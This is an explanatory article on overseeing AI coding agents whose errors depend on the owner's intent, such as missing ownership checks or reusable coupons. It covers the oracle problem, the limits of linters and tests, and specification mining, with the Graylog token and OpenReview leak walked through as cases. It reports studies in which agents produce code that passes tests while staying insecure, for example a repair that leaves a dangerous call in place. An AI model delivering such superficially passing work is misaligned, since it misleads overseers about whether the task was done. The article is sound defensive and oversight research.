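# Overseeing AI agents' work when correctness depends on intent rather than form

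## Authorization and business-logic flaws, and what overseeing an agent involves

An intent-dependent flaw is a program error that people can recognise only if they know what the program's owner wanted. The code is valid and runs, and its behaviour would be acceptable in another company's software. These flaws matter when overseeing AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a file editor. Agents now write a good deal of software, and whoever checks it has to judge it against what the owner wanted, which may not be written down.

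The difficulty appears even in a small web application that stores invoices. When a browser requests the address ending in /invoices/312, the server runs a handler, a short piece of code that produces the reply for one kind of address. This handler checks that the visitor has logged in, looks up invoice 312 in the database and sends it back. If invoices are private to each customer's account, the handler has a serious flaw, because any customer can read other customers' invoices by changing the number in the address. If the application is a bookkeeping tool for one office whose staff share all their invoices, the same handler is correct.

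*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that searches for such flaws, compares this handler with another from the same file, which lets customers search invoices by the words in the memo line. The search handler writes an instruction for the database in SQL, the language most databases accept, and pastes the customer's search text into it between quotation marks. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the search text ends early and the database carries out the rest as an instruction. This is SQL injection, and it is wrong in every application because no owner wants visitors rewriting the database's instructions. A programmer can therefore state the rule against it once, before the application exists.

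Both repairs are small. The search handler has to send the customer's text separately from the instruction, so that the text can't change the instruction. The invoice handler has to look up the invoice whose number is 312 *and* whose account is the caller's. That extra condition is a repair only where invoices are private, and would be a bug in the shared office.

Authentication, which happens at login, establishes who the user is. Authorization determines what each user may do to each record. Duarte and colleagues write it as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true when user u may act on record r. The notation leaves out the action, though a user may be allowed to read a record but not delete it. If invoices are private, permitted(u, r) is true exactly when r belongs to u's account, and if they are shared, it is true for every logged-in u.

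A second relation, accepted(u, r), describes what the code actually lets through. The application has an authorization flaw when some pair (u, r) makes accepted true and permitted false. For the invoice handler, accepted(u, r) is true for every logged-in u, which creates many bad pairs in the private application and none in the shared one. A reader can work out accepted from the code alone, but the code gives at most hints about permitted. The opposite mistake, where permitted is true and accepted is false, locks customers out of their own invoices. Those customers will probably complain, while customers who can see too much have less reason to.

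### A missing check and a mistaken one

The invoice handler is missing its ownership check. Other programs have a check, but it tests the wrong person, record or role. These flaws are harder to spot because a reviewer who looks for a check will find one. GCVE's *CWE-285*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers both forms as improper authorization.

In 2025, Graylog, a program that companies use to collect and search the logs of their other systems, had a mistaken permission check in how it created access tokens. A token is a long string that a script presents in place of a login, and whoever holds it has the powers of the user it belongs to. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of test cases called AnonVul, traces the flaw step by step. Suppose A is an ordinary user who may create tokens only for A's own account,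 and B is an administrator. A sends a request to create a token and names B as its owner. The server looks up B but checks only whether A has permission to create tokens. A has that permission for A's own account, so the check passes, and the server creates a token that belongs to B and gives it to A. A can then act as the administrator. The attack requires only an ordinary account and B's user id, which was not secret.

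In the notation above, the operation required permitted(A, B's tokens), but the code tested permitted(A, A's tokens). Everything else about the request was normal. The server returned the same success message that A would get for creating a token legitimately.

Graylog (2025) announced the flaw on 24 June, rated it as high in severity and fixed it in version 6.2.4. The US government's entry on it, NVD's *CVE-2025-53106 Detail*, gives a score of 8.8 out of 10. Graylog advised customers who wanted to know whether anyone had attacked them to go through the audit log and compare the person who created each token with the person it was for. The two should usually match, but the notice adds that some users may have legitimate reasons to create tokens for others, and that customers in doubt should review the user's actual permissions. So even after the company had found and fixed the flaw, a log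 entry showing that A made a token for B did not settle whether anything improper had happened, because that depended on what each customer's organisation allowed.

### Money, sequence and the three tiers of flaw

Some rules limit how often a user may do something, rather than which records the user may access. *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, 2010) describes an online shop with single-use coupons. Because of a programming error, a customer can apply the same coupon repeatedly until the price reaches zero. With a 5-euro coupon and a 20-euro basket, that takes four clicks. The customer is entitled to use both the basket and the coupon, and each subtraction is correct. Reusing the coupon is wrong only because this shop meant each one to work once.

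This is a business-logic flaw, meaning behaviour that is valid for software in general but breaks a rule of the particular application. Other examples are refunding an order twice and shipping goods before payment clears in a shop that does not sell on credit. Such flaws do not seem rare. *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (2014) reports ten previously unknown ones in a test of seven e-commerce applications.

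Yang and colleagues sort software flaws into three tiers according to what the broken rule is about. Flaws in the bottom tier, like writing past the end of a block of memory, break rules of the language runtime, the machinery that executes a program and manages its memory. Flaws in the middle tier, like SQL injection, break rules about components that many applications share, such as databases and file systems. Flaws in the top tier break policies that one application sets for its own users, records and workflows, as in the invoice handler, Graylog token and coupon examples. Yang and colleagues call this whole tier business logic, including authorization, though the term is also commonly used only for rules like the coupon's. The tiers overlap a little, and some of their own cases fall into more than one. The sorting matters for oversight because it shows who can state the rule. A language's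 designers can say what a program may do with memory, but only the shop can say how often a coupon works.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), published by a software security foundation, ranks broken access control, the industry's term for authorization failures, first and injection fifth. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses that OWASP counts under broken access control. The data cover more than 2.8 million applications, but OWASP warns that they mostly reflect what the industry can test for automatically, and that some risks may never be reliably testable. An automatic test without access to the owner's rule will miss many violations of it, so the true share is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

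### The OpenReview leak

Many machine-learning conferences run their peer review on a website called OpenReview. Reviewers there are anonymous to authors, and at many conferences authors are anonymous to reviewers. On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned of a bug that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend acceptance or rejection). By their account, OpenReview fixed it in about an hour. An hour later they learned that a file with the details of some 10,000 submissions was already circulating. The people who exploited the bug had collected names for 45% of the conference's papers. Early the next morning, the organisers found that someone had named the reviewers in public comments on 600 papers.

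A write-up by Atoms traces the fault to a search over user profiles. The search took the name of a group, such as the reviewers of one submission, and returned the people in it. The organisers of another conference, ACL, described a bug that allowed unauthorized access to these identities, and NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* reports that the exposure affected many conferences. Conference staff need a lookup roughly like this to run the review, so a request that is routine from a programme chair is a serious breach when a stranger sends it and gets the same answer. Whether a name should be disclosed also depends on timing, since an author's name is secret during blind review but appears on the published paper.

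ICLR found that outsiders had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. It froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair and restored the text and scores of all reviews to what they were when the discussion began. It went back that far because of when the flaw had appeared. The organisers had received reports that people may have been exploiting it since 11 November, and ICLR's later retrospective dated it to three weeks before the attacker collected the names. During those weeks the site kept serving a very large community of programmers, and the conference heard nothing of the flaw. ICLR reports that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which suggests that these measures protected the decisions. But as Duarte and colleagues point out, nobody could make the reviewers anonymous again.

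### Specifications, oracles and the oracle problem

We can call this behaviour wrong only if we have something to compare it with. A specification states what a program should do. It can be as small as one example ("customer 7 must not see invoice 312") or as large as a full logical description of permitted(u, r) for every user u and record r. An oracle is whatever determines whether an observed behaviour is right. It might be a line of code that checks a result, a second program that does the same job as the first, or a person looking at the screen.

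Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define these ideas formally. A test is a sequence *a* of actions on a program and its observed responses. An oracle D is a function that returns true (acceptable) or false (not acceptable) for a test, though it may give no answer for some tests. They also imagine an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(*a*) implies G(*a*)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(*a*) implies D(*a*)).

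Let *a* be the sequence in which a test logs in as customer 7, requests invoice 312, which belongs to customer 9, and receives it. Let D be the simple oracle that accepts any reply free of error messages, so D(*a*) is true. If invoices are private, G(*a*) is false and D is unsound. If they are shared, G(*a*) is true and D's verdict is correct. The program, the test and D are the same in both cases. Only G differs, and Barr and colleagues say nobody can know G except in trivial cases.

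The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a program's desired behaviour from behaviour that may be wrong for a given input. Researchers have made much more progress on generating inputs automatically than on judging the outputs. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the oracle. The oracle comes from a formal specification in 317 of them and from other sources, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, in 245. Another 76 rely on what the survey calls implicit oracles, which catch faults that are obvious in nearly any program, such as a crash. The remaining 56 address cases where no automatic oracle exists and aim to reduce the human tester's effort.

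Most of these oracles would miss the flaw in the invoice handler. The handler does not crash, so an implicit oracle would not catch it. Comparing it with last year's version helps only if that version was right. A formal specification would expose the flaw, but Felmetsger and colleagues observe that web applications rarely have specifications, formal or informal. Barr and colleagues conclude that when no other oracle is available, a person must serve as one, and that person may know the informal expectations and the customs of the trade. Much of the difficulty in overseeing agents is that they produce more output than this person has time to check.

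### What an agent does, and what it means to oversee one

Suppose the owner of the invoice site gives an agent a one-line instruction to let customers download their invoices as PDFs. The agent searches the project for similar features, reads several of them, writes a new handler, runs the existing tests, reads the error messages, edits the code and runs the tests again. A larger job can take hours. At the end, the agent returns the changed files and a short summary.

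The agent has also settled questions that the instruction left open, such as whether two people at the same firm may download each other's invoices, whether a cancelled invoice should appear in the list, and whether a download link should still work after the customer has logged out or a colleague has forwarded it. The instruction expresses its authorization rule only through the word "their". If the agent overlooks that word and writes a handler that serves any invoice to any logged-in user, a test in which a customer downloads her own invoice will still pass.

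The study of how to supervise work like this is called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for the problem of supervising an agent whose work takes too long to evaluate properly every time. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The real measure of the robot's work is how satisfied the owner would be after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training run, so the robot learns from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper proposes studying a setting in which the agent receives its reward, the score it learns from, on only a small fraction of occasions, while researchers judge it on all of them. One of the paper's illustrations is close to the invoice case. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray mobile phone, because somebody probably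 wants the phone back. Asking the people in the office would settle doubtful cases, but the robot cannot ask about everything.

As language models improved, the emphasis moved from the cost of oversight to people's ability to do it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term "scalable oversight" now covers both concerns. It refers to methods for judging or training AI systems when the work is too long or too hard for people to check directly, including having other AI systems do part of the checking.

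Intent-dependent flaws fit this definition a little awkwardly. An agent's work may well be too long for anyone to read, in which case the obstacle is the effort of checking it, as it was with the cleaning robot. But the invoice handler is only a few lines long, and any competent programmer can understand it. Even a reviewer much more skilled than the agent, human or machine, could not tell from the code alone whether it is correct. The site's owner, who may not program at all, could settle the question if someone asked whether customers may see each other's invoices.

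## Why static analysis, linters and tests let these flaws pass

Software usually goes through several automatic checks before anyone consults its owner, and an agent can run all of them by itself. Each check compares the program with a reference, such as a list of bad patterns or an expected output. The flaw in the invoice handler passes these checks because the reference rarely includes the owner's rule about who may see which invoice.

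### Linters, type checkers and taint analysis

A linter compares source text with a list of patterns its developers consider bad, such as an unused variable or a call to a function with a known weakness. The invoice handler contains none of these patterns.

A type checker checks that each part of a program receives the kind of value it expects. It would reject a handler that passed a customer's name where the database expects an invoice number. But it doesn't catch the handler's actual mistake, which is never comparing the caller's account number with the one on the invoice. Both are the same kind of value, and leaving out the comparison breaks no type rule. Programmers can build some policy into types, for instance by defining a type for "an invoice that the caller owns" and letting only values of that type leave the server. The type checker then enforces the rule everywhere, but somebody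 who knows the rule has to write it down first.

Taint analysis follows data through a program and needs lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. A source is where data from outsiders enters, such as a form field or the address of a web request. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if an outsider controls its input, such as running SQL. A sanitizer is an operation that makes the data safe for a particular sink. The analyser marks every value that comes from a source, carries the mark through assignments, string joins and function calls, and removes it at a sanitizer. If a marked value reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path.

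This works well on the search handler. The analyser marks the customer's memo text when it enters from a form, and the SQL string inherits the mark when the program pastes the text into it. Nothing removes the mark before the database runs the string, so the analyser reports SQL injection. The report disappears once a programmer repairs the code to pass the text separately from the SQL instruction.

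In the invoice handler, the number 312 also comes from an outsider and reaches the database, but it is passed as a separate value, so the analyser reports nothing. Adding the missing ownership condition does not change this path, so the analyser gives the same clean result for the flawed and repaired handlers. A programmer could list "sending an invoice to the browser" as a sink and the ownership comparison as its sanitizer. Taint analysis would then find the flaw, but the same lists would raise a false alarm in the office where everyone shares invoices.

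Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, give a more general reason. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, are good at spotting dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Among AI-generated programs that passed their functional tests but failed a security test, the analysers reported the right type of weakness in only 15%. They also reported it in 12% of the secure programs, so a warning did little to distinguish insecure programs from secure ones. Many of these flaws, such as storing passwords with a weak hash, do not depend on anyone's intent, so the difficulty with missing code extends beyond authorization.

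### Rules that look for a guard

Some analysers have authorization rules, but these rely on convention because the analyser doesn't have the application's policy. In many web frameworks, a handler that touches private data normally has a guard, such as a login requirement declared above the function or a call that checks permissions. The analyser reports handlers that lack one.

A guard rule helps when a project has a convention and somebody forgot to follow it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 publicly deployed web applications that agents had written almost entirely. In one, the agent added a function that checks the caller's access key and applied it to a new group of addresses, but left 11 older handlers without it. A guard rule would have listed all 11. The study attributes 110 of its 1,186 flaws to incomplete changes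 of this kind.

However, a guard rule checks only that a guard is present. Graylog's token handler had a permission check, but it tested the wrong user. The invoice handler has a login check, which would satisfy many such rules. Guard rules also raise false alarms on code that needs no guard, such as a public price list. In one comparison, the popular analysers CodeQL and Semgrep found none of 30 real access-control flaws.

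### One program text and two policies

Better patterns would catch more flaws, but no checker whose verdict depends only on the program text can catch every flaw without also flagging correct programs. Suppose the company with private invoices and the office with shared ones run exactly the same program. The checker must return the same verdict for both, but "flawed" is wrong for the office and "correct" is wrong for the company with private invoices.

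Adding randomness does not help. If C answers "flawed" with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p about the private invoices and with probability p about the shared ones, and these two error probabilities always add up to 1. If a fraction q of all companies running this text keep invoices private, C does best by always giving the answer that fits the more common policy, which is wrong for min(q, 1 − q) of them. C could also answer "cannot tell", which is correct but leaves the owner to answer the question.

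Rahman and colleagues included some tasks whose security tests enforce requirements that the prompt never states. Every method they tried for judging the code did poorly on those tasks.

This limit differs from Rice's theorem, which programmers usually cite to explain why static analysis is imperfect. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The program text still determines the answer, but there is no general way to calculate it. Engineers get around this by accepting some false alarms, restricting the language or proving things about one program at a time.

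The invoice handler's code does not determine whether its behaviour is right, so more computing power would not help. One sentence from the owner about what the handler should do would. Formal proof needs that information too, because it shows only that a program meets a specification somebody has supplied.

However, a checker rarely has to judge a handler alone, because the repository, the full collection of a project's files, usually contains evidence of the policy. The invoices table may have a column for the account, and eleven other handlers may filter by it. The page may be headed "Your invoices", and a help text may explain how to share one with a colleague. Two companies with opposite policies could have the same handler but would seldom have identical repositories. In the notation above, q might be 0.6 among all repositories that contain this handler and 0.99 among those where every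 other handler filters by account. In the latter group, assuming that invoices are private would be wrong only one time in a hundred.

So the argument shows that fixed rules fail, because they treat the handler the same way wherever it appears. A checker that infers the policy from the handler's context might still work. It can still be wrong, and experiments are needed to measure how often.

Neighbouring code can also be misleading evidence of intent. If none of the neighbouring handlers filter by account, the invoices may be shared, or all eleven handlers may contain the same mistake. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), shows that agents copy mistakes from existing code. The researchers asked three recent agents to write a new web application in a repository that already held up to five finished ones, which the task did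 not require them to consult. Compared with an empty repository, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower when the existing applications had security flaws, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

Those effects are small, and the evidence on authorization is thin. Fourteen of the 24 scenarios tested authorization, but the flaws that spread most were of other kinds, such as poorly protected passwords. The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to work from the surrounding code. Insecure examples there cut the share of secure solutions by 35 percentage points, but the flaws were memory errors, which are wrong whatever the owner wants. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain a flawed piece of code, about three-quarters of the answers cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project.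 Inferring the owner's intent from neighbouring code would go wrong in the same way.

### Tests and the belief behind them

A unit test runs a small part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Tests can catch flaws that depend on intent because the expected result can express the owner's rule. A test that logs in as customer 7, requests customer 9's invoice and expects a refusal would expose the flaw in the invoice handler, but somebody has to think of writing it.

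If an agent has misread the instruction about PDF downloads and lets any logged-in user fetch any invoice, the tests it writes will share the mistake. A thorough agent may even add a test that a user can fetch a colleague's invoice, and that test will pass. The tests compare accepted with the agent's mistaken version of the rule, permitted′(u, r), instead of the owner's rule, permitted. They will catch code that differs from what the agent meant but miss every case where the owner meant something else.

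Coverage figures do not reveal a missing ownership check, because they measure how many of the program's existing lines the tests ran. A test that successfully fetches one invoice may run every line of the handler, giving it full coverage even though the check is absent.

Tests written by someone else remove this shared misunderstanding, and several studies have looked at how far such tests can be trusted. A March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An automatic grader runs tests on each proposed fix. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models for three of the projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They judged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests not good enough to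 merge.

That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. If that 68% counts as a perfect score, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

Not all of these rejections concern intent. Maintainers could reject a fix because it failed to solve the reported problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, which included wordy code and departures from the project's standards. Code quality is largely a matter of style, though owners also want contributors to follow a project's unwritten habits. A failure to solve the problem is closer to a misunderstanding of intent, but this group also includes ordinary bugs. Passing tests therefore hid a misunderstanding in at most half of cases, and probably far fewer. The agents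 also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally revise their work after comments. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

Tests can also require more than the task does. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The best models had gone from solving 23.3% of its public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

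Some tests required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, so they failed solutions that worked. Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably have inferred. Other tests were too weak and passed incomplete fixes, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the overly strict tests are incomplete oracles and the weak ones are unsound. OpenAI attributes the strictness to the fact that a programmer wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

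The investigating agents had access to each task's repository because nearby code and conventions often settle what an ambiguous prompt means. This supports the reply to the two-policies argument, but the reply has limits, since some requirements were impossible to infer even with the repository open.

Benchmark designers can avoid unfair tests by tying each one to the written task. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of 56 web services, adds a stricter hidden test only if the specification given to the agent supports it. But a benchmark built this way can't measure whether an agent gets an unwritten rule right.

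### Failures that no test reports

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied "silent failures", meaning code that passes its functional tests but is insecure. They gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems and obtained 1,030 usable runs. Automatic screening flagged 252 of the passing results as suspicious, and manual review confirmed 170 of them. In 82 of these, the agent left out a necessary protection, in 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a protection that an attacker could get around. In a typical case, an agent was asked to repair code that built a system command from user input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests still passed because they used only harmless input.

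The study shows that this happens, but its rate of 170 out of 1,030 does not carry over to current agents, because all seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers also chose tasks to find varied failures rather than a representative sample.

The screening also favoured flaws with a recognisable pattern. It combined a scanner for dangerous Python code with a score based on sources and sinks, and flagged programs that scored 15 or more. A value from a web request added 4 points. A dangerous sink added at least 6, multiplied by 1.5 if a source was also present, and the program got 10 more points if the original weakness was still recognisable in the code. The search handler, with its pasted SQL, would score at least 23. The invoice handler has a source but no dangerous sink, so it would reach only 14 even with the extra 10 points. If the programs contained silent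 failures like the invoice handler's, the study would have missed most of them.

### How often agent-written applications have these flaws

The security company Tenzai asked five coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, to build the same three web applications, using identical prompts that described the required functions but gave no security advice. According to the researchers' summary in the programme of the AppSec Day Israel security conference (2026), scanners, AI attackers and human checking found 70 flaws in the 15 applications. None was an exploitable SQL injection, because the agents consistently sent customers' text to the database separately from the SQL command. The agents handled simple authorization rules reasonably well but did much worse as the rules became more complicated.

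Tenzai's prompts gave clear and detailed guidance on authorization, so at least some of these failures happened because the agents implemented a stated rule badly. The business-logic flaws fit the intent explanation better. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that where the prompt did not require orders to be positive, four of the five agents built a shop that accepted negative ones, and three allowed products with negative prices. Hardly any shop wants this, but an accounting system may use negative quantities for returns, so a general rule against them would also be wrong. The test covered only fifteen applications, and Tenzai had no human programmers build the same three applications for comparison.

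Smaller tests suggest the same gap between stating a rule and implementing it correctly. Ong and Vikati (2026) checked whether agents followed explicit requirements, for example that an ordinary user must be refused the administrators' page. In their results, published by Amplifying, Claude Code met 84.7% of the stated requirements and Codex 83.3%, over six sessions each with models from early 2026. Not all of these requirements concerned authorization. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test of three agents that each built a game and a web application. All three produced broken access control in both, and their games accepted scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them on the server.

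The largest sample is Deng and colleagues' 200 deployed applications, of which 91% had at least one flaw and 64% had broken access control. The rate of broken access control in OWASP's data is about 3.7%, but Deng and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the two datasets cover different applications and use different methods to find flaws. They attribute 55.5% of all flaws to security rules that the code needed but the user had not stated. Many of these rules, such as hashing passwords, apply to every application, so the 55.5% figure doesn't measure intent-dependent flaws either.

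Deng and colleagues also recreated the situations behind 70 of the flaws and had agents do the work again. With a short prompt from a non-expert, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Asking for code "ready for production" cut the rate to 11.0%. A more detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because agents followed the instructions more literally and used less judgement. Adding detail to a prompt therefore may not make the code safer if the prompt specifies the wrong things.

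Benchmarks with executable attacks give cleaner numbers. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write the server side of web applications, tested whether each one worked and then attacked it. According to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), roughly half of the working applications in the original study were exploitable. The share was lower in more recent runs reported in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), where three runs without any security prompting produced 73 working applications, of which 22 (30%) were exploitable. The true share is probably higher, since *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates its attacks automatically, marked more than twice as many solutions insecure as the original attacks did. These figures combine authorization flaws with SQL injection and other weaknesses, so they don't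 show how common authorization flaws are on their own.

In Andročec's own experiment, Claude Code and Codex built 400 applications, half of them with an added paragraph of security requirements, including one that users may act only on their own resources. Scanners reported about a third fewer findings per application with the paragraph than without it. Nobody confirmed that the findings were real flaws, and more than a fifth of them concerned outdated or vulnerable components. Scanning can hardly detect whether the agents followed the requirement about users' own resources, so the experiment doesn't show whether that requirement prevented any authorization flaws.

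Human auditors face a milder version of the same problem. In Deng and colleagues' study, two reviewers with security expertise had to agree that each flaw was exploitable, working from the source code and the live site. The published method does not include asking the owners what they intended. That matters little when an application shows patient records to strangers, because this is clearly a flaw. Where the intended policy was less obvious, the reviewers had to infer it, so their count may include some behaviour the owner intended and miss some the owner would have objected to.

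## Mining rules from a program's code and its runs

A project's files contain evidence of what its owner wants, and researchers were extracting rules from such evidence long before language models could read it. Specification mining uses a program's code, runs, tests or documents to infer the rules the program should obey. The early methods all assume that the program is mostly right, so its usual behavior is probably what somebody wanted. This assumption is plausible for an operating system with thousands of authors, but less clearly so for an application that a single agent wrote in an afternoon.

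### Common practice as evidence

*Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) describes a search for errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems that didn't require first writing down the rules those systems follow. Hundreds or thousands of Linux developers had created the rules with little coordination and documented almost none of them. The method starts from the source code and a template with blanks, such as "A must be paired with B" or "security check Y protects X". A tool fills the blanks with plausible combinations from the code, treats each result as if it were a rule, and counts how often the code follows it and how often it doesn't.

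The tool can find some errors without counting. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and using an empty pointer usually crashes the program. If a function uses a pointer and then tests whether it is empty, either the test is unnecessary or the earlier use is dangerous. The tool can report this contradiction from a single function.

A handler without an ownership check contradicts nothing in its own code, so the tool has to compare it with other handlers. Engler and colleagues rank suspected violations of this kind with the statistic

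z = (e/n − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

where n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p0 is a benchmark share, usually 0.9. The result is the number of standard errors by which the observed share e/n lies above or below the benchmark. A person then reads the suspected violations from the highest z downwards and stops when too many are false alarms. The researchers had first tried a fixed cut-off for z, but the results depended too much on where they put it.

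Suppose an application has 60 handlers that fetch a customer's record. The paper recommends ranking the opposite of each rule as well, so the table gives both values.

| Handlers that check ownership, out of 60 | z for "handlers check ownership" | z for "handlers do not check ownership" |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2.2 | −22.8 |
| 45 | −3.9 | −16.8 |
| 1 | −22.8 | 2.2 |
| 0 | −23.2 | 2.6 |

If 59 of the 60 handlers check ownership, the one exception is probably a bug, and its warning appears near the top of the list. If only 45 check, the fifteen suspicious handlers put customers in more danger, but their warnings rank much lower because the rule looks doubtful. If only one handler checks, the opposite rule scores 2.2 and the tool reports the only safe handler as the deviation. If none checks, the tool infers no ownership rule and reports nothing, because the opposite rule has no exceptions.

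The statistic also needs a fairly large program. If eleven of an application's twelve handlers filter by account, as in the earlier invoice example, z is only 0.19. The tool must also recognise whether a handler follows the rule. It would count the Graylog handler that Yang and colleagues describe as following the rule, because that handler checks a permission, though for the wrong person.

These methods worked well on operating systems. One checker used how often programmers tested a function's result to infer whether the function could fail, then looked for places where the test was missing. It found 195 errors in Linux and OpenBSD, with 37 false alarms. That ratio somewhat understates the share of false alarms, because the researchers rarely read a list to the end. They did not develop either system, so they sent almost all their findings to the developers, and many of the reports led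 to immediate repairs. The case studies leave out the template for security checks, so they don't show how well counting finds missing authorization.

### What runs add

Records of a program's runs show what people did with it, out of everything its source code allows. Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, uses such records to infer invariants, which are properties that should hold in every run. It adds code to the program to record the values of variables at chosen points, such as the end of each function. It starts with a long list of candidate properties from templates, such as that a variable is constant, that one variable is never larger than another, or that two are equal. It then discards every candidate that any run contradicts and outputs the rest as "likely invariants".

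Suppose someone tries out the invoice site by logging in as several customers in turn and opening the invoices listed for each. In every run, the customer's account matches the account on the invoice, so Daikon keeps this equality even though the handler never compares the two. In the office with shared invoices, Daikon discards the equality as soon as somebody opens a colleague's invoice. The runs can therefore reveal which policy applies when the handler's text can't, because in normal use people mostly do what the site's owner expects.

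The quality of Daikon's output depends on how varied the runs are. If the tester always logs in as customer 7, Daikon will also report that the customer number is always 7. Other invariants are true but useless. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list has at least zero elements, which holds in correct and faulty programs alike. Engler and colleagues noted in 2001 that Daikon had found very few errors, although its main purpose was to help programmers understand their code.

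Daikon's templates do not directly express rules about order, such as that payment must come before shipping. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) showed how to learn such rules from traces, which are logs of a program's calls, with their arguments and results. In its example, a server that accepts network connections has to open a socket (its end of a connection), attach it to an address, listen, accept each caller, exchange data and close the socket.

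The miner first links calls that use the same socket and cuts the trace into short scenarios around calls the user has chosen. It replaces the socket numbers with standard names, so scenarios about sockets 8 and 10 look alike. A learning algorithm then builds an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows in which each arrow stands for a call and is weighted by how often the scenarios use it. The miner deletes the rarely used arrows, and a person inspects the rest.

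The example server has a bug, an early exit that skips closing the socket. If the program rarely takes that exit, nearly all scenarios end with a close, so the automaton requires one. A verification tool can then compare every path through the code with the automaton and find the faulty exit.

The main experiment used programs for X11, a windowing system with a written rule about the selection, which is the text a user has marked for copying. A program that takes over the selection must pass on the time of the event that prompted it to do so. The miner couldn't learn this rule from all the programs at once, because there were few traces and several broke the rule. The researchers then added one program at a time, and an expert examined each one that did not fit the rule learned so far.

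The final automaton matched the written rule closely, but the expert had to examine 12 of the 16 programs. Five programs broke the rule. Two had bugs, while the other three used the selection for their own communication protocols, where breaking the rule did no harm. The automaton rejected all five, and the expert had to separate the bugs from the legitimate exceptions.

### Mining the rules of web applications

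Felmetsger and colleagues applied these ideas to authorization and business logic with a tool called Waler. They wrote scripts that used each web application as an ordinary visitor would, creating accounts, logging in and buying things, and ran Daikon on the records of those visits. They warn that an automatic crawler can't replace the scripts, because it doesn't follow the workflow the developer intended. Waler then explores the code, treating the visitor's inputs as unknowns, and looks for sequences of page requests that break a likely invariant.

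Many likely invariants are accidents of testing, so Waler has to choose among them. In an online shop called JspCart, Daikon inferred that anyone visiting the page for adding store settings is logged in, is an administrator, and has the test administrator's username. The code enforces the login on every path. It never checks for that username, so Waler discards that invariant. The code checks that the visitor is an administrator on one path, which goes through an index page that admits only administrators. But any customer can skip the index and request the settings page directly, and Waler reports this as a flaw.

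Four of JspCart's 45 administration pages lacked the administrator check. Engler and colleagues' statistic would give this pattern a z of only about 0.25, while Waler needs just one path with the check and one without.

Felmetsger and colleagues have Waler keep every equality between the logged-in user's session and the data in a database query, even if the code never checks it. Such equalities are rarely coincidences, and discarding the unchecked ones would make Waler miss applications in which no handler compares owners. On one message board, users edited only their own posts during the test runs, and from this Daikon inferred the rule that a post's author equals the logged-in user. The code did not enforce this rule, and Waler reported that any user could edit anyone's posts.

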